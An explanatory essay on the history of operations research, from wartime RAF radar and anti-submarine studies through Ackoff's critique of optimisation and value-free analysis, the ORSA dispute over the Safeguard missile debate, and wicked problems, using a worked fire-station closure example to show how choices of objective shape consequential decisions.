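# What the decline of technocratic operations research teaches about automating consequential decisions

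## Operations research and the optimisation model

Operations research (OR), or operational research in Britain, is the use of scientific and mathematical methods to support decisions in organisations. Its practitioners schedule airline crews, set stock levels for hospital blood banks and work out where ambulances should wait. The field began in the late 1930s, when British scientists started to study how the Royal Air Force used its new radar, and it grew during the Second World War into an advisory service for British, American and Canadian commanders. After the war it became a profession with its own societies, journals and degrees. Its characteristic product became the optimisation model, a mathematical description of a decision, used to find the choice that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits.

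### Scientists beside commanders

In the summer of 1938 Britain had radar stations on its south-east coast and a fast new fighter, the Hurricane, but an air exercise showed that the two did not yet work well together. A. P. Rowe, a senior figure in the radar work at Bawdsey Manor in Suffolk, proposed research into how the air force used the equipment, rather than into the equipment itself. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the name "operational research" apparently came from him. A small team under E. C. Williams worked on how to assess the radar reports and pass them on quickly. It also compared observers at the radar sets and found that airmen with six months of daily practice outperformed the scientists. Sir Hugh Dowding, head of Fighter Command, thought the work useful enough to ask in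 1939 for a permanent section at his headquarters.

Other commands followed. The physicist Patrick Blackett assembled a section at Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines (U-boats). One recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists. In September 1941 Blackett explained the idea to senior staff at the Admiralty, which led to his appointment as chief adviser on the subject. The notes of the talk survive as the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*. He argued that numerical thinking could help to "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". Scientists should take, say, six months of attacks, explain the results numerically, and then look for a change of tactics that would improve them. They should work in or near the operations room, because the records they needed were too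 secret to send elsewhere.

Coastal Command's study of depth charges became the classic case. Up to August 1941 only about one air attack in a hundred had certainly sunk its U-boat. Many of the charges were set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, which suited a boat that had dived some time before. The attack reports showed that in about 40 per cent of cases the boat was still visible or had been under for less than fifteen seconds. Those were the boats a crew could aim at. A 250-pound charge did serious damage only within 15 or 20 feet, so an explosion at 100 feet left them unharmed, and the charges needed a shallower setting.

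The National Research Council's 1951 committee report, *Operations Research*, says that the new depth was predicted to bring a fivefold gain and that it did. The official history gives reason for caution about how much of that gain came from the depth setting alone. A more powerful explosive arrived in April 1942, a fuse that could fire at 25 feet did not arrive until July, and the command was still disappointed with the results late that year. Photographs then showed that crews were missing by 50 to 60 yards in range, when they had believed they were missing by 20. The section recommended dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, and calculated that this would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. Coastal Command adopted the new spacing in March 1943.

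Some of the section's work used equations. It judged patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic, by calculating the expected number of sightings as u = A × D, where D is the number of surfaced U-boats per unit of area and A is the area the aircraft swept. That area was the hours flown times the speed times the effective width of the search. If there were fewer sightings than the formula predicted, either the enemy had changed his habits or the search had become less efficient. On this basis the section predicted that the patrols would be decisive against the U-boats, while critics wanted the aircraft for bombing Germany. Between May and early August 1943 the patrols sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. But night sightings never reached the level the section had forecast, and U-boat losses fell at once when the boats went back to crossing submerged in August.

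Officers still made the decisions. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor strengthened the Biscay patrols, but not at the expense of convoy protection or the bombing offensive. Harold Larnder, who by then led the Coastal Command section, advised scientists in a 1943 memorandum to consult serving officers from the start of an investigation because they had experience that scientists lacked. Squadrons were sometimes right when they disagreed with theorists. A radar laboratory had calculated that aircraft would detect more submarines the higher they flew. Some squadrons disputed this, and the section's analysis of actual flights found little or no gain above 2,000 feet with the radar then in use. Relations were generally good, though Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists arrived with preconceived ideas and set out to prove them.

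### Industry, defence and the city

Miser (1980) estimates in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis* that Britain, Canada and the United States had employed perhaps 700 scientists on such work by 1945. Many of them expected it to transfer to peacetime. The National Research Council committee charged with promoting that transfer described OR as the scientific study of the operations of large organisations, meant to give top administrators a quantitative basis for decisions. The committee placed matters of taste, ethics and the choice of key staff largely outside the field, and left responsibility for decisions with the administrator. It thought OR's position in the organisation mattered as much as its technique, and that OR ceased to be OR if it was "tucked away in some obscure corner of the organization chart".

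Coal, steel and manufacturing were early users of operations research. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) lists the Field Investigation Group of Britain's National Coal Board among the largest civilian groups. An early textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research* (Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff, 1957), dates the field's firm foothold in American industry to 1951. In *Operational Research*, Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023) judge that transport has benefited most, chiefly since the 1960s, and that airlines and railways could not run at their present scale without optimisation. Defence planners used models to choose weapons as well as tactics. For instance, they estimated how guns of different weight, calibre and rate of fire would change the outcome of air combat. Such comparisons grew into defence systems analysis. City and local governments also commissioned studies of school assignments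 and, in New York, of where to station fire companies.

Operations research changed as it spread. Little of the wartime work had involved mathematical modelling, as the historian William Thomas points out in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), and most of it consisted of gathering evidence and asking whether current practice needed rethinking. By the mid-1950s the profession was adopting linear programming, queueing theory and other techniques that had mostly originated elsewhere, and within a few years these dominated its identity. Russell Ackoff, who co-wrote the 1957 textbook, later became the best-known critic of the result. Thomas sees a strong case for the mathematics. Managers and consultants were already better at general investigation than OR's promoters admitted, while the mathematics offered something clearly new, and without it the profession might not have kept its vitality.

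### The parts of an optimisation model

An optimisation model starts from its decision variables, the quantities someone is free to choose, which mathematicians collect under the letter x. The objective function f(x) is the formula that scores each possible choice, such as total cost or average response time. The constraints are the limits a choice must respect: a budget, a number of vehicles, a legal maximum. The data are the measured numbers that fill in the formulas. The solution is the choice with the best score among all those that respect the limits. In general form:

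maximise or minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b

Solving the model means finding, among all choices x that keep the quantities g(x) at or below their limits b, the one with the highest or lowest f(x). *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, sets out the same form for minimisation. The form is attractive because the user states the problem and an algorithm finds the action, which Boyd and Vandenberghe summarise as "say what you want, not how to get it".

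Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls that when he began to mechanise planning for the US Air Force in 1946, his model had no objective function. Suppose a planner must assign 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70 × 69 × 68 × ... × 1 possible assignments, which is more than 10 to the power of 100 and too many for any computer to compare one by one. People therefore relied on an experienced leader to issue ground rules that narrowed the choices. In mid-1947 Dantzig made the objective explicit, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the best solution to a linear program without examining every possibility. In a linear program, the objective and every constraint are sums of the variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Dantzig later singled out replacing ground rules with objective functions as one of three early contributions, according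 to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

At one of Dantzig's first public talks on linear programming, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that everyone knew the world was non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that the talk had stated its axioms, and that people could use the method if their application satisfied them and should not otherwise. This was a fair defence of the mathematics, but it left users to judge whether the axioms fitted their case.

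Miser describes a school desegregation model that illustrates all the parts. Around 1970 the school board of Alachua County, Florida, which includes Gainesville, had to produce a desegregation plan that a federal court would accept, and two scientists at the University of Florida built a model for it. For the elementary schools, the decision variables were the numbers of black and white pupils to send from each of 298 locations to each of 11 schools. The objective was to minimise the total distance that the 6,887 pupils travelled. The constraints required every school to be filled to capacity, every bus ride to be no longer than ten miles, and the share of black pupils in each school to be between 25 and 35 percent. The data were pupil counts and street distances.

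The model produced a plan that school officials put into effect with minor changes. Compared with an assignment that ignored race, it added 20 percent to the distance elementary pupils rode by bus, less than many people had feared. But the courts had never said what degree of balance they required, and the board, in Miser's word, chose the band of 25 to 35 percent "arbitrarily". Eight of the eleven schools ended up at the limits of the band, four at 25 percent and four at 35. The choice of band therefore determined much of the plan, and a different band would very probably have changed which children went to which schools.

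### Two fire stations

In a smaller, invented case, a city must close one of two fire stations. Engines now reach the calls that the closure would affect in four minutes, and every other call in the city in four minutes or less.

| | Close station A | Close station B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls affected each year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Response time for those calls | rises from 4 to 5 minutes | rises from 4 to 8 minutes |
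| Total added minutes each year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Longest response time | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

Let a equal 1 if the city closes A and 0 if it does not, and let b do the same for B. The constraint a + b = 1 means that exactly one station closes. An analyst who wants to minimise total added minutes writes the objective as 1,000a + 800b, and the solution is to close B. An analyst who wants to minimise the longest response time writes 5a + 8b, and the solution is to close A. Both used the same data and calculated correctly. They disagree about whether 800 minutes of delay spread over 200 calls is better or worse than 1,000 minutes spread over 1,000 calls, and no calculation can settle that.

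If the city combines the two measures into one score, someone still has to decide how much weight each gets. Suppose it adds them together and counts each minute of the longest response time as equal to w added minutes. Closing A then scores 1,000 + 5w and closing B scores 800 + 8w, so closing A scores lower when w is more than about 67. A hard limit, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than six minutes, would mean closing A, but someone would have to justify setting the limit at six minutes.

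### Judgements before the solving

Problem formulation means deciding what counts as the problem, the options, the boundary and success before solving starts. Pidd, describing OR as textbooks often present it, lists the analyst's tasks in order: identify the decision maker, draw a boundary, identify the possible actions and their outcomes, link them in a model, then feed in data and calculate. In the fire-station case, the early steps matter most.

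Pidd asks of any analysis that promises improvement, "improvement for whom?" The client is the person or body that commissions the analysis and can act on it, here perhaps the city council. A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by the decision or can help or block it, whether or not they are the client, such as families near each station, the firefighters and their union. A council that answers to the whole city may find total minutes the natural measure, while a family near station B will look at the eight minutes.

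The model's boundary matters as much. If an engine from the next town could reach station B's district in five minutes, closing B would add only 200 minutes a year and leave the longest response at five minutes, no worse than closing A. The two objectives would then no longer conflict. An analyst who models only the city's own stations would miss this. The instruction to close one station also sets a boundary, because it rules out keeping both open with smaller crews or raising taxes.

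The analyst also has to define success and choose a way to measure it. Minutes of delay are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about, which here is people hurt and homes lost. If harm grows with the square of the delay, closing A gives a harm score of 1,000 × 1² = 1,000 and closing B gives 200 × 4² = 3,200, so even an analyst who adds up harm across the whole city would keep B open. Errors in the call counts can also change the result. With 250 calls near B instead of 200, the two closures would add the same total minutes of delay, and an error of that size is easy to make if the records don't separate false alarms from fires.

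*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) makes the general argument that specifying an objective immediately brings in value judgements, and that simplifications that look self-evident can hide more of them. One of its examples is a model that reduces a decision to the dollar value of a fine. This is not a reason to prefer a fire chief's unexplained instinct. Thomas credits the early modellers with turning tacit considerations into something people could compare and debate. A resident can dispute "minimise total added minutes" far more easily than a hunch, but she has to hear of it in time, and someone has to be obliged to answer her.

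An arrangement is technocratic when technical experts frame and settle a decision, while those affected supply data or receive the answer. Pidd describes how this can lead analysts to reason that if they have considered all the information and made no errors, their answer must be correct, so anyone who objects is irrational and all that remains is to sell the result. Wartime OR mostly avoided this because the officers who would use the scientists' advice worked alongside them and could refuse it.

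The danger is greatest with a consequential decision, one that materially changes people's lives, rights or safety and is hard to reverse. Closing a fire station is one example, because once the city has sold the building and dispersed the crew, it cannot easily undo a bad choice of objective. In the 1960s a council might have given the whole task to an OR analyst. Today it could ask an AI system to propose the objective, gather the data, solve the model and draft the recommendation. In either case, the analyst or the AI system would be choosing between 1,000 short delays and 200 long ones, far from the people who will live with the result.

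## How analysts lost contact with the people they served

Wartime analysts worked alongside the officers who used their advice. In 1978 Russell Ackoff told the annual conference of Britain's Operational Research Society that their successors had lost touch with the organisations they were supposed to help, and that "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried". He published the lecture as *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979). Ackoff had helped found the Operations Research Society of America, served as its president in 1956 and 1957, and built one of the first university departments in the field. He blamed academic operations research and the professional societies for the decline, and accepted a share of the blame because he had helped start both.

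Ackoff had come to this view gradually, as *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009) from INFORMS, the American society's successor, recounts. In 1970 he wrote that OR's progress had been mostly technical and that the field needed to get better at social problems and strategic decisions. In a 1972 address, which the journal *Operations Research* printed the next year, he compared professional meetings to wakes. He said speakers explained how they had reduced messes, his word for systems of interacting problems, to single problems, and the problems to models, until "models were murdered by excessive exposure to the elements of mathematics". He titled a 1977 paper, listed in *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, "Optimization + objectivity = opt out". By 1987 he was writing about the field, "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me".

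### Techniques in search of problems

Ackoff's account begins in the universities. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that, by the mid-1960s, people who had never practised OR taught most OR courses in America. Textbook exercises come with the objective, constraints and data already specified, so a student can become very good at solving models without having to find out what a manager's problem is, or whether the manager has described it correctly.

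Graduates took these habits to work. Ackoff argued that the situations analysts faced had determined what OR was in its first two decades, but that its techniques now determined which situations analysts would face. In a passage quoted by Pidd, he wrote that practitioners "sought, selected and distorted" problems to suit their favourite methods. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the Pentagon for more than a decade, made a similar complaint in one of the 19 letters in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). He said that analysts applied sophisticated techniques to shaky assumptions, then simplified further to make the techniques fit. They had compared mixes of anti-submarine forces for years but almost ignored mines, and had compared radars for bombing blind but overlooked bombing by accurate navigation. Garwin also suspected that the armed services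 found some of the missing options unattractive, so the client's preferences may have narrowed these studies as much as the analysts' training did.

Analysts also moved within their organisations. Ackoff blamed academic OR for dispersing them among departments and displacing them from the positions they had held. The National Research Council committee had warned in 1951 against putting OR in an obscure part of the organisation. A group that reports to the head of production can improve the factory's schedule, but it is badly placed to ask whether the factory should be making the product. Senior managers have little reason to keep consulting a group that brings them only scheduling problems. Ackoff said that managers had come to regard OR as "mathematical masturbation".

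By 1979 Ackoff thought that operations research had also completely lost the wartime mixture of disciplines, such as Blackett had assembled at Coastal Command. He held that "physical", "psychological" and "economic" describe different points of view on the same situation, not different kinds of problem, and that some points of view are more useful than others in a given case. A team whose members all have the same training is less likely to notice when it has picked the wrong point of view.

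The journals reinforced this. A 1967 letter to *Operations Research*, *On the Nature and Form of Operations Research*, objected that the journal had copied the form of the physical sciences, which did not suit a young applied field. In 1976 the social scientist Fred Emery, citing the journal's editor Hugh Miser, argued that journals rewarded new mathematics over observed results. Two years later the essay *OR/MS: Dead or Dying?* described a third generation of faculty who cared more about whether a result was publishable than about solving practical problems. Those faculty then taught the next generation of students. Ackoff (1987) described the profession as descending from market-oriented to output-oriented to input-oriented, meaning that it had once started from what organisations needed and now started from what it could contribute.

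Most of this evidence comes from insiders, and Ackoff was a disappointed one. He offered recollections and arguments but did not count courses or distorted problems. His chronology is also too simple. According to INFORMS, *The Economist* reported from an international conference at Oxford in September 1957 that the Americans were more concerned with elaborating techniques and studying large systems, and the British with practical cases. The teachers who had never practised took over years later, so they cannot have started the American preference for technique, though they may well have entrenched it.

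Defence analysts also lost contact for a reason that universities did not cause. Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, had directed the US Navy's operations research during the war. He recalled in his letter that designers' estimates of their own weapons were usually too optimistic by a factor of three, and that until analysts corrected their assumptions with battle data, a precise analysis could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Nobody had battle data for a nuclear war, and Morse wrote that many of the newer analysts had never seen casualties in battle prove their optimistic forecasts wrong.

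### Clients, staff and the public

An analyst can work closely with the client and still not know the people who must carry out the decision or live with it. Ackoff's account of displaced groups and sceptical managers is mostly about contact with the client. When analysts lose that contact, they answer questions that nobody in authority has asked, and their reports go unread.

When analysts lose contact with the staff who carry out a decision, the client accepts the analysis and then little happens. Pidd traces many such failures to the belief, described in the previous section, that analysts with a correct answer need only sell it. He cites corporate planning departments that produced large, impressive plans their companies rarely carried out. Larnder's wartime advice to consult serving officers early guarded against this, as did Ackoff's demand that analysts plan with people instead of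 for them.

An analyst's work can succeed in every other respect and still lack contact with the people who bear its effects. Pidd gives the example of a decision that raises shareholder value through large-scale job losses. The client may be delighted, and the managers may carry it out efficiently. Changes in university teaching do little to explain this lack of contact, and returning to the wartime arrangement would not fix it, because the wartime scientists served commanders.

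Ackoff did try to work for people without power. He advised residents of Mantua, a poor black neighbourhood near his university in Philadelphia, where several gangs regularly fought each other. A residents' group, the Young Great Society, produced a newspaper, organised a school service and started a local radio system. The title of his 1970 paper on the project, "A black ghetto's research on a university", reversed the usual roles of researcher and subject. But because the advice came from white people, the residents had to keep it secret for their own sake, so even here the analysts could not deal openly with the whole neighbourhood.

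### The case against optimisation

Ackoff had two arguments against the way OR was practised as well as his account of how it had drifted. His argument against optimisation has four steps:

1. The solution to an optimisation model is the best of the choices that the model contains.
2. It is also the best choice in the world only if the model describes the situation correctly, and goes on doing so.
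3. Situations keep changing, partly because organisations and their rivals act to change them.
4. Organisations revise their models more slowly than that.

An optimal solution therefore soon stops being optimal. Pidd reports that Ackoff called the underlying approach "predict and prepare", in which the analyst forecasts the future as if it were already fixed and the organisation prepares for it. Ackoff thought successful organisations also took some control over their future.

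In the previous section's case of two fire stations, for example, an analyst who minimises total delay closes B, because that adds 800 minutes a year (four for each of 200 calls) and closing A adds 1,000. Closing B remains the right choice as long as its district produces fewer than 250 calls a year. If those calls grow by 10 per cent a year, they reach 242 in the second year after the closure and 266 in the third, when closing A instead would cause less delay.

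One reply is to solve the model again, which works well where new data arrive quickly and decisions are easy to reverse. Pidd cites the large optimisation models behind dynamic pricing, in which a seller keeps changing prices as conditions change, as evidence that Ackoff underrated what mathematics could do for strategy. In such a business the fourth step is false. But if the city has already sold station B, solving the model again in the third year can only show that the sale was a mistake.

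A better reply for decisions of that kind is to build a robust model, which analysts use to find a choice that works reasonably well across a range of possible futures. Suppose the analyst expects between 150 and 300 calls a year near B. Closing B would add between 600 and 1,200 minutes of delay, while closing A would add 1,000. If the city wants to limit the worst total delay, it should close A, because 1,000 is less than 1,200. If it wants to limit its regret, meaning how much worse its choice could turn out than the alternative, it should close B, because the regret is at most 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 minutes, compared with up to 1,000 − 600 = 400 for closing A.

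So a robust model can protect a city against the call volumes that someone thought to include. It doesn't protect against a change outside that range, such as the neighbouring town closing its own station, and it can't determine which of the two definitions of robustness to use. Ackoff's conclusion still holds for slow decisions that are hard to undo. It is much weaker for scheduling and similar work, where Pidd notes that Ackoff never denied the value of OR.

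### The case against objectivity

Ackoff's second target was the analyst who claims to be free of values. The reasoning is shorter:

1. A model needs an objective and a boundary, and choosing them requires judgements about what matters and to whom.
2. An analyst who claims to be value-free does not offer these judgements as his own or open them to debate.
3. They have to come from somewhere, and the client sets the question and pays for the answer.

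On this view, the supposedly neutral analyst has adopted the client's values without saying so. The fire-station example in the previous section supports the first step, since the same data favoured closing A or B depending on the objective. The third step is too strong. An analyst might take his objective from his profession's habits, such as using total minutes because they are easy to add up. He might also show the council which option is best under each of several objectives. He would still have chosen which objectives to show, but the council could see that there was a choice. The argument shows that the values come from someone, very often the client.

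The stronger objection is that independence from the client is worth having, and that analysts who stop aiming at objectivity may lose it. Morse's letter gives an example from 1949, when he was deputy director of a group that evaluated weapons for the American military chiefs and had to predict how the B-36 bomber would perform. The designers supplied optimistic figures. Officers and civilians with war experience lowered them, and the group reported the aircraft's inadequacies, which according to Morse even General Curtis LeMay eventually accepted. Because the group shared its client's aim of having bombers that worked, it could tell the client that this one fell short. An analyst can adopt a client's ends and still be independent about the facts. Ackoff's argument is about the ends, and reading it as permission to bend the facts would be a bad mistake.

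In practice the two are hard to keep apart, as ORSA discovered when it tried to enforce professional standards in a political fight.

### The verdict on the missile debate

In 1969 the Nixon administration asked the Senate to fund Safeguard, an antiballistic missile system. Its supporters argued that it would protect Minuteman, the force of 1,000 American missiles in underground silos, from a Soviet first strike. On 23 April two professors told a Senate committee how many undefended Minutemen would survive such a strike after 1975. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed Safeguard, said about 250. Albert Wohlstetter of the University of Chicago, whom the Federation of American Scientists described as a mathematical logician turned strategist, doubted that even 50 would. Senator Henry Jackson pressed the witnesses on the discrepancy, according to Kishi (岸)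 in *二つの学会* ("Two Societies"), a Japanese account of the affair. The Senate backed Safeguard in August by a single vote.

A simplified calculation shows how two competent people could differ so much. Suppose the Soviet Union aims one warhead at each of 1,000 missile silos, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, as Wohlstetter assumed. Suppose also, for illustration, that one warhead in five fails on the way. The attack then destroys 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 760 missiles and leaves 240. If the attacker can instantly retarget spare warheads to replace every failure, it destroys 950 and leaves 50. Rathjens said this retargeting ability was the main difference between the two analyses. Wohlstetter's defenders disagreed, because he had reached much the same result without retargeting by assuming more warheads of a smaller size.

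In November 1969 Wohlstetter, an ORSA member, asked the society to investigate the professional conduct of the debate. Its Council appointed a committee, which reported in May 1971, and the society published the report as a special issue of *Operations Research* that September. The main text was eleven pages of guidelines for practitioners. A long appendix applied such standards to the Senate debate and found against Safeguard's opponents. *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (Eggert, 1971) quotes its verdict that their testimony had been "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". The Council adopted the guidelines as the society's position but published the appendix without the same endorsement. Few outsiders noticed the difference. Senator Jackson, a leading supporter of Safeguard, put the appendix into the Congressional Record, and Donald Rumsfeld wrote from the White House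 to thank the society for "a magnificent service". Rathjens and two of the other scientists, Steven Weinberg and MIT's president Jerome Wiesner, replied with a 26-page statement that called the society's performance the most outrageous by any American professional society they knew of.

Part of the committee's standard was ordinary good practice. Analysts should do sound work, test how far their results depend on their assumptions, and let their adversaries see the analysis. By these measures, the opponents had made real mistakes. In a letter defending the committee, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey pointed out that Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman alone, although the system had other purposes. Miser, a committee member and the journal's editor, maintained that nobody had shown any of the committee's findings to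 be wrong.

The committee also required supporters of the ABM to show that it was desirable in at least one reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents to show that it was undesirable in all of them. Garwin read this several times and could make no sense of it. He wrote that car insurance is desirable in some futures, but whether to buy it depends on its price and on how likely those futures are. R. Stanley La Vallee, who broadly welcomed the inquiry, observed that by this test no one could ever object to a drug that helped one kind of patient. Garwin thought the missile case was even worse, because the Soviet Union would choose the circumstances and could build just enough missiles to overwhelm the defence.

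Members also objected to the procedure. The society had judged nonmembers by rules it wrote afterwards, which Saul Gass compared to writing the rules for a game that was already over. Five members of the Council dissented because they thought the society should not take on the "quasi-judicial function" of investigating individuals. One of the five, John Little, told Wohlstetter at a meeting of about 200 people in Anaheim that November that he could have submitted a paper against Rathjens to the journal instead. Miser replied to the charge of unfairness that the committee had invited the MIT scientists to take part, sent them a draft and offered to print their comments, but they had refused.

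The most damaging criticism was that the committee had examined the wrong question. Douglas Brooks, an ORSA member who approved of the guidelines, accused it of "the cardinal sin in operations research, choosing an inappropriate framework". Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, separates three issues that the Senate faced: whether Minuteman needed protection, whether Safeguard would provide it, and whether Safeguard was worth having despite its political drawbacks. Supporters had mostly argued about the need and opponents about whether the system would work. The committee examined the need almost exclusively, so it judged the opponents on the issue they had said least about. Doty adds that the argument over how many Minutemen would survive assumed a Soviet force of up to 500 large missiles, close to the one size at which Safeguard would make a difference. If the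 force were much smaller, enough Minutemen would survive without Safeguard, and if it were larger, the attack would overwhelm the defence.

Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that the committee knew its inquiry was narrow and that a full study of American defence was far beyond its means. He described the difficulty fairly, but three critics of the report wrote in the *Washington Post* that Wohlstetter had suggested those narrow issues in his letter of complaint. The committee had no client in the usual sense, but if the critics were right, it took its question from the person who asked for the inquiry, much as one would expect from Ackoff's argument. Yet Paul Gottfried, another member, had a good point in its favour. Nobody referees newspaper articles or testimony to Congress, and scientists who rely on their reputations there ought to answer to someone. A professional body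 can check whether a witness misread a graph or misstated a source, but it has no comparable authority over which question the witness should have answered, and ORSA made both kinds of judgement in the same tone in its appendix.

### Replies from practice

Ackoff's criticism had little influence in the United States, his main target, but a great deal in Britain. Many people in the field thought he had described it wrongly. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* (1979) was milder, warning that OR might lose its identity and dissolve into other fields but arguing that better practice and research could still redirect it. Others defended particular techniques. In 1978 and 1979 the journal *Interfaces* published a dispute over the value of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in which Peter Kolesar replied to what he called "the quick and dirty crowd". *The Last Mohicans of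 OR* (1979) dismissed the dispute as a symptom and urged the journal's readers to debate Ackoff's challenge to the whole field.

British practitioners had the best grounds for rejecting the charge that technique had come to dominate the field. Pidd says that most British graduate courses already worked closely with practitioners and included projects inside organisations. In 1983 the Operational Research Society set up a commission to find out what its members did. It reported in 1986 that members made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, though statistics and other quantitative methods were common. Members also said that success took political skill, meaning the ability to get things done in an organisation.

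The commission let practitioners decide what counted as OR, so it was likely to find variety, and it could not show that American practice was the same. Its findings are also compatible with much of what Ackoff said. If practitioners rarely used the mathematics that filled the journals, then the journals had drifted away from practice. Even sympathetic practitioners found Ackoff's advice hard to follow. Sims (1981), in *The Practice of OR*, drew on his own and his colleagues' attempts to follow it and wrote mainly about the obstacles. The political skill that the commission's practitioners valued would have kept them in touch with clients and with the staff who had to act, but it gave them no particular reason to seek out the people the decision would affect.

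## Problems, messes and wicked problems

Critics of the society's report on the missile debate said that it had examined the wrong question. In the early 1970s, critics of technocratic planning described situations in which the hard part is choosing the question. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described "wicked problems" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* in 1973. Ackoff's account of "messes" followed a year later. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, call the two ideas very close. They overlap, but Ackoff was mainly concerned with how problems interact, while Rittel and Webber were mainly concerned with the lack of an agreed statement of the problem.

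### How a problem comes out of a mess

Ackoff defined a mess as "a set of external conditions that produces dissatisfaction" (quoted in The Open University's *Managing complexity*). He described it as a system of problems, in the way that a physical body is a system of atoms. He took from the philosophers William James and John Dewey the idea that decision-makers start from confusion and dissatisfaction, not from a ready-made problem. An analyst then picks out one strand, gives it an objective and a boundary, and leaves out the rest. The resulting problem is an abstraction that nobody can observe. For example, people in a city see late fire engines, a budget deficit and new houses going up, and an analyst constructs the question "which station should we close?" from them.

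Leaving out the rest is risky because the strands interact. In the fire-station example, closing B adds 800 minutes of delay a year (four minutes on each of 200 calls) and closing A adds 1,000, so the fire department closes B. Meanwhile, the roads department puts speed humps on a street where cars have been hitting children. Engines from A would use that street to reach B's district, and no other engines need it. If the humps delay each engine by two minutes, closing B adds 1,200 minutes (200 × 6), and closing A would have been better, even though each department solved its own problem correctly.

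An analyst who put the closures and the humps into one model would catch this mistake, but would also have to weigh injured children against delayed engines, a comparison that neither department had to make alone. Widening a model's boundary captures more interactions and usually brings in more comparisons of this sort. Ackoff's own example was urban life. He thought that health, crime, education, transport and racial tension could improve only if planners treated them together.

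He did allow for exceptions, which he called difficulties. These are simple situations that improve when someone extracts one problem and solves it. He also thought the best way to deal with a problem was to dissolve it by redesigning either the thing that has the problem or its surroundings. If the city fitted sprinklers throughout B's district, for instance, a slower engine would matter much less.

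The Open University treats a mess only as a distinction the practitioner draws, but it is partly a property of the situation too. Although an analyst chooses how much to look at, the humps slow the engines whatever anyone calls the situation.

### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber used "wicked" in the sense of malignant or tricky, and called the opposite kind of problem "tame". Their ten properties fall into five groups:

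- Nobody can give a definitive formulation. One can regard any wicked problem as a symptom of another, and it has several possible explanations, each pointing to a different remedy. Someone who puts street crime down to a shortage of police will want to recruit more, while someone who blames a shortage of jobs will not.
- There is no stopping rule. Planners cannot list all the possible solutions, so they never know that they have found the best one. They stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
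- There is no final test. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently. Consequences also go on spreading for years, so no day comes when all the results are in.
- There are no free trials. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away again. Scientists may put forward hypotheses that turn out to be false, but a planner, in Rittel and Webber's words, "has no right to be wrong", because people have to live with the result.
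- Every case is essentially unique. Two cities that plan an underground railway may look alike and still differ in the one respect that matters most.

Rittel and Webber argued that the techniques of operations research become usable only after someone has made the most important decisions. They considered defining the possible solutions and the measure of performance to be the wicked part of the work, and very likely more important than the search for an optimum that follows.

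### Four cases

| | Routing lorries | Proving a theorem | Setting a hospital waiting-list rule | Siting an airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed formulation | Usually | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | In part | No |
| Stopping point | When further savings are too small to matter | When the proof is complete | None | None, except a deadline |
| Test of success | Cost and punctuality | A check of each step | Several, which can conflict | None that all sides accept |
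| Second attempt | The next morning | At any time | Possible, but not for patients already harmed | Hardly ever |
| Lessons from other cases | Many | Many | Some | Few |

A lorry with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and a fleet has far more possibilities. Routing belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is both fast and exact in every large case. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, however, modern heuristics, which search for good answers without guaranteeing the best, come close to the optimum on routing problems of realistic size. The firm also knows what it wants from its routes and can tell by the evening whether it got it. If the cheapest routes send lorries past bedrooms at night, routing becomes contentious because residents object, although the amount of computation hardly changes.

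Proving a theorem can be harder still. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but it was a tame problem throughout because everyone agreed on what would count as a proof. Failed attempts took up mathematicians' time but harmed no one else. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is a less definite task, and good mathematicians disagree about it.

The hospital rule combines a mathematical problem with a choice about what to minimise. Suppose one operating theatre has four patients who need an hour each and one who needs four hours. If the surgeon takes the short operations first, the patients wait 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, an average of 2. If the long operation goes first, they wait 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 4.4. Taking the shortest first provably gives the lowest average wait. But if new one-hour patients keep arriving, the patient who needs four hours may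 never reach the front. No proof can establish that the hospital should minimise the average wait rather than the longest wait, the harm done by waiting, or the time people spend unable to work.

The waiting list may also change in response to the rule. The Open University describes how new roads have created traffic when planners expected them to relieve congestion. Shorter waits might likewise encourage doctors to refer more patients. But the hospital can try a rule for six months, look at the results and change it, so choosing a rule is a less wicked problem than building a runway.

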